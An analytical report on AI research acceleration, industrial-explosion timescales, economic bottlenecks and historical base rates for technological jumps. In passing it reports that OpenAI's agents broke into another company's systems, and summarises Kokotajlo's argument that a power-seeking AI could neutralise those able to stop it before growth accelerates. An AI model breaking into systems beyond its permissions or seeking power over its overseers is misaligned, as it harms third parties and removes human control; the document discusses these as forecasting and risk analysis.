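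None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. An agent can work all day on something useless, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better ideas. People intervened in over half of the cases where OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures, since the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

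Surveys show a similar difference. When METR (2026) asked technical staff in the spring how AI tools had changed their work, the median answer was that they worked three times as fast but their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR thought even these answers might be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic's estimate implies a figure closer to 40.

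Measuring the progress of the models themselves avoids this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and is only 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. But METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

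Progress can speed up without any automation of research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers started training them to reason step by step. Another new method could have contributed to the more recent acceleration, which is a reason for caution about METR's guess that AI assistance accounts for 80 per cent of it. However, METR compared Anthropic's progress with the period after March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the one in April 2024.

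Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Chan and colleagues think the gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

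### What would have to be measured

Tadepalli argues that the usual equation hides an important distinction by treating enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. The equation implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already handle. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency rises quickly, the laboratory soon has an enormous number of AI researchers, but their work is held up until people finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability rises quickly, AI can do almost every task, but the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. So an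 explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r.

Tadepalli estimates an r of 1.07 for efficiency, so doubling the total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed. The estimate for capability is 3.45, well above 1. It relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do. If people were doing 40 per cent of the work, their share would fall to 16 per cent after one doubling and about 6 per cent after two.

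The 60 per cent figure depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli estimated that share from 96 tasks in METR's tests, and a real laboratory may have a different mix. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which could be the most serious bottleneck. It treats better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue only as a gain in efficiency, although it might matter far more.

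When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of cases. That figure depends on the ranges and on the model being right, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more useful finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that improvement range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold a year.

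Laboratories could therefore help most by reporting how much computing power their models need to reach a fixed score, and how quickly that amount is falling. Ord also wants them to report generation times. To measure how much a chip shortage would slow research, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful innovations they produce.

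A single dramatic trend wouldn't show whether AI research could open such a gap. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could become infinite just because an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it was still poor at learning new skills. Tiny differences near the threshold between accelerating and fading growth determine which one happens, and the available measurements are far too rough to detect them.

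### One developer or several

An explosion would put AI far ahead of people, but it would put one laboratory far ahead of the others only if they couldn't keep up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best private ones. Suppose a rival follows the path in their calculation four months behind the leader. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.9 times as good as the rival's. Once the leader is progressing ten times as fast, its software is about 18 times as good, even though the delay is still four months.

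A minimum generation time would limit this. In Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum, a rival six months behind eventually settles at two doublings behind, so the leader remains four times as capable. If each three-month generation brought a tenfold improvement instead, the leader would be 100 times as capable. The gap between laboratories therefore depends on both how long each generation takes and how much it improves on the last.

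Several companies are automating their research at about the same time, which favours a close race, but secrecy could change that. Anthropic said it had removed information from METR's assessment because it "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it knows things other developers don't. A company could also hide its lead by using its best AI only for research. Rivals could still hire its staff or rediscover its ideas.

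The leader might also have to pause. In July 2026, OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. At today's pace, the leader loses little ground in a two-week pause. If research were ten times as fast, a rival that kept going would make 20 weeks' worth of today's progress in that time, enough to overtake a leader that had been only a week or so ahead.

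The gap would also shrink if the leader reached a limit that its rivals could reach too. A laboratory six months behind would get there six months later, so the leader would have only those six months to turn its better AI into a lasting advantage, such as factories, weapons or control of the chip supply.

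## How quickly ability changes the physical world

Six months is a short time to build anything large. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, treats as roughly the best current practice in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Most factories take one to two years. A laboratory could therefore be far ahead of its rivals in software and still have no more steel, electricity or soldiers to draw on than before.

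### Three clocks

It helps to measure separately how fast AI improves, how fast it produces discoveries and plans, and how fast people turn those into factories, laws and habits.

AI itself changes fastest. A large training run may take three months, but the computing power used in leading runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Methods also improve, so each year developers need only about a third as much computing power to reach the same performance.

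Discovery can be almost as fast when a computer can do the whole job. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. Drug developers still need experiments, because they can't fully predict how a drug will act on a protein from the protein's shape.

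Testing and building take much longer than design. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Even that was unusually quick, since new drugs commonly spend six years or more in human trials. Some of the waiting is procedural. The regulators' key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. Chip plants take longer than the vaccine did. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

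Habits can take decades to change. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of American factory machinery in 1899 and only about half by 1920. Owners had laid out their factories around a single steam engine, and they gained little from electricity until they rearranged the factories. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones says that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. He adds that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency held a race for robot cars in 2005.

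The same head start creates a larger gap when growth is faster. If AI ability doubles every month, a six-month lead means the 64-fold gap described earlier, but if industry doubles every year, the same lead means only 1.41 times as many factories.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose engineers take 100 weeks to develop a new battery, spending 90 on design and analysis and 10 waiting to see how the cells age. AI speeds up only the design and analysis.

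| Speed of design and analysis | Weeks of design and analysis | Weeks of ageing tests | Total weeks | Speed of whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 times faster |
| Instantaneous | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 times faster |

However good the AI becomes, it can't speed up the project more than tenfold, the limit that Thorstad described. Making design ten times faster saves 81 weeks, and making it ten times faster again saves only about 8.

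In many projects the slow part is much larger. If a drug needs four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials, making the laboratory work instantaneous cuts the total from twelve years to eight, so the project is only 1.5 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that the ageing tests take a fixed time, but engineers can work on shortening them too. Halving the tests to five weeks would raise the maximum speed-up from ten to twenty, so once design is fast, engineers have the most to gain from faster tests. The wait also delays results more than it limits their number, since a firm with a hundred test rigs can age a hundred batteries at once and have all the results after ten weeks.

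### Weak links in a whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to economic growth. In their model, an economy needs all of its many tasks done, as a car needs both an engine and brakes. Firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At 0 it doesn't help at all, while at 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because most estimates for capital and labour as a whole are below 1. They also point out that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, because computing became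 so abundant that an extra unit is worth very little.

If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for about a third of the economy, and infinite productivity there would raise output by about 19 per cent. But that estimate depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were 0.5, the gain would be 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The formula also holds the output of every other task fixed, so it doesn't count what millions of displaced office workers might produce in other jobs.

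To see how fast machines have taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people were still doing.

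A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains only afterwards, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If machines still did only the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth since then.

These estimates lean hard on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1.

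### Slow growth or an explosion

In the model, automation raises output, which pays for more research, which produces ideas that improve the machines and lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti then project this process into the future using two sets of numbers.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private sector. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and Jones's revised slides from May 2026 raise the 2040 figure to 13 per cent. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If people keep even 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls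 to about 0.5 per cent, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

What separates the two is a measure of how strongly the loop reinforces itself, and the threshold is again 1. By the paper's rough formula it is

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

with the automation rate in per cent a year. The private sector's 1.7 per cent gives almost exactly 1, and the computer industry's 4 per cent gives about 2. The break-even rate is therefore about 1.75 per cent, well within the error of anything ChatGPT could estimate. For the next few decades this matters less than it seems to, because an economy near the threshold changes very slowly on either side of it.

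In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the model omits much of what makes AI different. In the model, new ideas help with every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI improving itself. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the population. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is far easier than building a model with them.

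Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts most of the structure of Jones and Tonetti's argument but disputes the dates. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring an old building or calming a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at all economically necessary work by about 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Some weak links would remain, such as energy, but an economy can increase its energy supply faster than its number of adult workers.

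### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They expect this period to begin soon after AI's total research effort matches that of the world's human researchers, which they think is fairly likely to happen within years.

The argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. This is because each year greater efficiency lets the same chips run about ten times as many AI researchers, and the supply of chips for running them grows about 2.5-fold. After AI catches up with people, the combined human and AI research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

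MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how much extra effort a century of progress in a decade would take, using the same kind of equation that economists apply to AI software. Allowing for duplicated work, progress ten times as fast takes about 22 times today's effort. Because ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow 40 per cent a year instead of 4 to keep up that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over ten years, which is enough for more than three centuries of progress.

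MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this ignores experiments, but give several reasons to think that experiments wouldn't change the result. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Scientists with almost unlimited thinking available could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning one experiment and analysing its data. They would also have strong reasons to buy more equipment and, later, to have robots run it. AI researchers could be expert in many fields at once, while human brains did not evolve for science. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for another tenfold increase in the effort required and still find much more than enough available.

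The weakest part is how they combine thinking with physical work. In a footnote they give thinking 70 per cent of the weight in research and physical inputs 30 per cent, and use a formula in which more thinking can always make up for too few experiments. This is the same as setting σ to 1. If σ were 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy, and physical inputs stayed the same, even infinite thinking would raise total research effort by only about 1.7 times. Neither value of σ comes from measuring how science as a whole would respond to a large influx of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory answers for AI research alone, which suggests that σ would be hard to measure for all of science.

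Averaging across fields also supports this argument less well than it supports a general claim about progress. A century of new mathematics would be valuable, but a state trying to outproduce its rivals needs better metallurgy, power stations and machine tools.

People would not make decisions faster just because technology advanced faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a quite different and much riskier course of action.

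### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Davidson, expect industry to grow explosively once robots can do nearly all skilled physical work, because factories could then produce the robots that run the next factories.

In their simple example, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three quarters of the factories are doing this at any time. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Robots might multiply faster. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock could replace five people who each earn $50,000 a year. With running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under six months. They also cite fruit flies, which can double their total weight in less than a week, as an indication of what is physically possible, although the need for planning permission could slow the growth of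 factories.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, bases his estimate on real production data. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others: so much electricity and ore for a tonne of aluminium, so much aluminium for an aircraft. From these and records of each industry's equipment, he calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself if machines did all the work with 2017 methods. His series adds the complications one at a time, with plants running day and night as they would in wartime:

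| What the calculation includes | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years |
| A large share of output going to consumption | 2.2 years |

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the doubling time would be four to eight months if production methods were redesigned for robots and all output were reinvested.

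The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services and has few machines suited to making robots. The second part of the series estimates about five years if 13 per cent of national output goes into the automated sector, and about twelve years if only 0.1 per cent does. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

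Binder's figures and those of Jones and Tonetti conflict less than they seem to. Binder assumes that AI can already operate robots at every industrial task, and Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines can do everything. They disagree about when that will happen and what to measure. Jones and Tonetti measure income, much of which people spend on care, teaching and other services. Binder measures physical output, such as steel and drones, which an economy can produce without using robots for childcare. His measure is more useful in a war or an arms race.

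He also argues that a few tasks machines can't do would delay growth less than one might think. If machines could do nineteen of every twenty industrial tasks, the workers they freed could all move to the twentieth, and output could grow twenty-fold before workers ran short. This works only if the freed workers can learn the task, and retraining accountants as electricians, for example, takes time.

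Even the fast version leaves competitors some time. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But a four-month head start, about the current gap between the best private and open AI models, gives only 1.26 times as much.

### Going round a bottleneck

Greater intelligence can find a way around a slow step, or it can just reach that step sooner and still have to wait. AlphaFold gave biologists a way around one. They once spent months working out a protein's shape, and now they can often look up a prediction instead. Driverless cars are closer to the second case. They could handle ordinary driving fairly early, but their makers then spent many years on rare situations.

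Whether a slow step can be avoided depends a good deal on why it is slow. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. If a blood test at six months could predict survival, the trial could be ten times shorter, and an AI might find such a test in old medical records. Somebody would still have to show that the test works for a new kind of drug, for which there are no old records. Scarce materials usually have more expensive substitutes. Binder estimates that the economy would exhaust cheap oil after growing about fourfold. Electrifying everything with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would then lengthen the doubling time of output from one year to about two.

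Other steps are slow because people want them to be. Public consultation gives residents a chance to object to a power station, and a better design from an AI would not remove their reason for objecting. A company could build in another country, though, and Binder thinks some country would always allow it because the profits would be so large.

Breaking something is also much easier than building it. An economy needs nearly all its links to work, so AI has to improve most of them before people become much richer, but an attacker needs to damage only one. Jones concludes that weak links may delay AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, and gives the example of someone using a superhuman programmer to hack the financial system. A leader with a large advantage in software but an ordinary number of factories might therefore do better by crippling a rival's power grid than by trying to outbuild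 the rival.

### Output as a late signal

Kokotajlo argues that world output is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to change how things turn out. Advances in AI could cause both this loss of control and faster economic growth, but the two might depend on different AI capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them. Unless someone can show that the two coincide, people could lose control years before or years after growth speeds up.

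He expects the decisive shift in power to come before world economic growth accelerates. Selling a new technology to the whole world takes years, whereas an AI that wanted power would only need to neutralise those who could stop it. His historical example is European expansion. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear that they would come to dominate the world. But world output was still on much the same path as in antiquity, and its growth rate didn't rise strongly until around 1850.

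The example is hard to dispute for the peoples of Mexico and Peru, but it is weaker for Asia, where, as Sharman argues, Europeans had no general military superiority until about 1750. Christiano, who discussed the argument with Kokotajlo, still expects growth to speed up first, partly because he thinks companies will develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies.

Output figures can also be misleading because prices change. When machines make a product very cheaply, it may count for less in the national accounts even as the quantity rises sharply. Farming employed a large share of American workers in 1900 and now produces less than 1 per cent of national output, although farms grow far more food than they did then. For this reason, Binder does not convert his forecasts into GDP.

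As of 2026, AI is highly capable, but the data show little effect on economic output. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at some leading laboratories. Binder reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly tracker of 12 American economic indicators, finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Output and productivity are growing at close to their usual rates. Real interest rates, which should rise if savers expect to be much richer soon, are high but not clearly outside their historical range.

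The tracker rates two indicators as strong evidence of a takeoff: the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and the share of business assets that consists of software and research. Both were rising long before today's AI, and the method counts a continuing trend as evidence, so neither rating indicates a recent break. Three other indicators give mild evidence, including slightly faster growth in electricity generation.

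Kokotajlo would expect ordinary output growth alongside rapidly improving AI shortly before a point of no return. Jones and Tonetti's slower case predicts the same combination, and Kapoor and colleagues expect it if organisations set the pace. It fits less well with Jones and Tonetti's faster case, in which growth begins at 4.2 per cent, though machines outside the computer industry could still start to improve that fast later. Someone worried about a decisive lead would learn more from tracking how quickly the numbers of robots and power stations grow, and how well the best AI can attack a defended network, than from output growth.

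The limits and the proposed time scales differ by kind of impact:

| Kind of impact | Limiting step | Time scales proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Training runs, computing power, and people who have to check or adopt the work | Months for a new generation of AI; years or decades for organisations to rearrange their work around it |
| Scientific | Experiments and trials that take a fixed time | MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century of progress in under ten years, once AI matches human researchers. Jones and Tonetti, slower case: economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 |
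| Industrial | Construction, electricity supply, and tasks that robots can't yet do | Binder: about five years for the first doubling of output, then one every four months to two years. Jones and Tonetti, slower case: a doubling about every 28 years at the growth rate of 2075 |
| Political | Human deliberation, legal procedure and consent | Weeks for an emergency decision by a regulator, and years for most new laws. Kokotajlo: people could lose control years before output accelerates |

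## When historical base rates mislead

Electric motors took about forty years to spread through American factories, and many people expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. Others reason from the rise of humans and expect a much more sudden change. A good deal of their disagreement comes from choosing different past cases.

### One rule, two answers

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record of past trials into a forecast. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

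(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the trials are alike, and that before the first trial every underlying frequency, from never to always, was equally likely.

Suppose a forecaster studies 100 past technologies and finds that none of them let its owner break the usual pattern of competition. Laplace's rule of succession then gives AI a 1 in 102 chance of doing so, or about 1 per cent. Another forecaster treats AI as a new kind of general intelligence. The only earlier case is humans, who did break the pattern, so the same rule gives AI a two-thirds chance.

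Neither number is very reliable. Nobody can say how many technologies there have been, because the steam engine could count as one or as a dozen. A forecaster who split the same history into 1,000 pieces would get 0.1 per cent without having learned anything new. The two thirds comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, since the rule gives one half when there are no cases. It also depends on leaving out other animals. Counting chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins, crows and octopuses as further kinds of general intelligence gives one break in six cases, which lowers the estimate to 25 per cent.

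A forecaster can also combine the two classes. If the technologies get 90 per cent of the weight and the human case 10 per cent, the estimate is 7.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the human case. With equal weights, the estimate is 34 per cent. It depends far more on the weights than on the exact number of technologies, and Laplace's rule gives no way to choose the weights.

### Jumps in past technologies

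AI Impacts spent several years replacing imagined counts like these with data. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from ship sizes and bridge spans to explosives and chess programs.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The invention has brought 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

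AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says that the group gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, some by offering a bounty and some by searching online for graphs with sudden jumps. It then investigated those for which it could find data. Because the group did not choose the trends at random, its results are at most a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

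They found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, in 20 of the 38 trends. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. These are some of the clearest:

| Event | Measure | Change | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | From over a week to a few hours | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About four times the speed of the fastest liner | 351 |
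| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | From about 2 times that of TNT to about 4,500 times | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | From about 14 hours to 24 minutes, for a journey from Moscow to New York | About 500 |
| A new ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

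Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how the flight record could jump although aeroplanes improved gradually. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liners a few years later, but it could not cross an ocean. By the time aeroplanes had the necessary range of about 1,600 miles, they were already far faster than ships. The same effect made the codebreaking machine suddenly useful once it took less than a day. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile's jump by noticing that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes.

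Each trend had one large, robust jump every thousand years on average, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one, so Laplace's rule gives 33 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The figures differ because "break" here means a jump in a technical measure at any point in its history, whereas the forecaster with 100 technologies was asking about a break in competition.

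A less selective sample gives a lower figure. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at 50 technologies and finds 12 that seemed to involve big jumps. It estimates that about a third of these would survive closer study, leaving 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and even that may be too high.

AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect large jumps more often in AI than in other technologies. Good's feedback loop did not persuade its researchers, because such loops are common and very few grow fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess program ratings and image recognition accuracy, had a jump of even ten years.

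However, the method can hardly detect a large jump in a trend that is already fast. If a measure doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a sudden thousandfold gain, and a hundred-year discontinuity requires a gain of about 10^30 times. On such a trend, an AI that was suddenly a hundred times as capable as its predecessor would not be counted, because the jump equals less than seven years of progress.

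The size of a jump is also a poor guide to its consequences. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of the trend. It never filled its holds, lost money for years, and was eventually used to lay telegraph cables. Penicillin saved many lives, but the researchers found no abrupt change in American deaths from syphilis when doctors started using it. They wanted to know whether AI might abruptly change the share of the world's wealth held by a single owner, but none of their 38 trends measures anything like that. The rarity of jumps is good evidence against expecting one in AI's abilities, but weak evidence about what would happen to competition.

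Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductivity, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the ceramic of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Such changes may matter more than a single jump. A leader gains little from a jump that rivals soon copy, but when the whole field speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of years behind faces a wider gap in capability.

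The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. If ship size was already accelerating, as naval records suggest, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether the Industrial Revolution was a break in history or part of a longer acceleration.

### Two million years of growth

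Robin Hanson, who expects growth to speed up again without leaving a single winner, divided economic history into periods of steady growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he fitted estimates of world output going back two million years with three "modes", each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. These are the figures from his preferred version:

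| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

This version dates industry's dominance so late because it treats the Industrial Revolution as a long, slow transition that was still under way when Hanson wrote. In a simpler version, industrial output doubles every 15 years. Actual growth has not come close to the faster of the two rates. According to David Roodman's study of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

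Hanson then estimated how fast a new mode would grow if it differed from industry as much as the earlier modes differed from one another. His preferred model gives a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks. To estimate when the change would come, he assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as hunting or farming did. The preferred model gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, while the simpler model's dates included 2032 and 2066. With only two earlier transitions as data, a small change in the model shifts the predicted date by decades. Hanson later wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

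The choice of units makes an even bigger difference. Two transitions in two million years implies a chance of 1 in 100,000 in any decade. But output went through about 26 doublings in Hanson's table, so there was one transition for every 13 doublings. If output now doubles every 20 years, that works out at roughly 4 per cent a decade. Counting years makes sense if new modes arrive at random, like asteroid impacts, but counting doublings makes more sense if an economy has to reach a certain size or level of technology first, as Hanson supposed.

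Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), found continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. He started from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger population produces more inventions for everyone. For most of history, better technology also meant more food and therefore more people. Together these effects make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, as in Davidson's formula for a country's output.

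Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. People in all four regions had the same kind of brain, so the result supports the view that large differences in power can come from the number of minds sharing ideas. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals.

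This acceleration has since stopped. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, as richer families have had fewer children. Extra output no longer led to more people, which broke the loop. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* allows that machine intelligence could change this by replacing human labour.

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the long acceleration ever happened. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), he traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found very little support for steady acceleration in other evidence, including archaeological data that he thinks economists had not used before. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks this could equally well have been a one-off change. His main conclusion is that nobody knows much about growth before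 modern times.

Christiano replied that the figures for the years between AD 1 and 1500 are probably too unreliable to use. An error of 50 per cent in the population of AD 1 would remove the apparent acceleration. But he thought this should make people less certain about both accounts, since the idea of a few separate revolutions relies on equally rough impressions of the past. He thought continuous acceleration fit the better data after 1500 well, and a series of steady modes fit them badly.

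The forecast therefore depends heavily on where the record begins. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, so someone who looks only at that period will expect 2 per cent to continue. Over ten thousand years, however, the growth rate has risen enormously, which suggests it will rise again. AI Impacts considers it unclear which period deserves more weight. Garfinkel's doubts weaken the case for acceleration, but they don't make the recent period a better guide, because on his account a long stretch of steady growth has ended abruptly at least once. Neither record separates the leader's growth from everyone else's, so even a new growth mode could leave the balance between rivals unchanged.

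### How a record can mislead

A historical record can't show the effect of something that never varied within it. Suppose 100,000 lorries, each weighing less than 20 tonnes, have crossed a bridge safely. Laplace's rule gives the next lorry about a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing the bridge down, but that estimate is useless if the lorry weighs 60 tonnes. People who expect a large capability gap to break the historical pattern think the record of human competition has the same limitation, because human rivals have similar minds.

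Engineers know that weight matters to a bridge because they have tested beams until they broke. Nobody has a comparable test for whether historical patterns of competition depend on the competitors having similar minds, so AI may differ from past competitors in a way that leaves those patterns intact.

Counting cases can make a record look stronger than it is. Four of the ten large, robust events that AI Impacts found involved crossing the Atlantic faster. The ship *Great Eastern* had a part in two of the ten, including the second telegraph cable, which it laid. The history of growth contains only two or three transitions, no matter how many data points a researcher has for the years between them.

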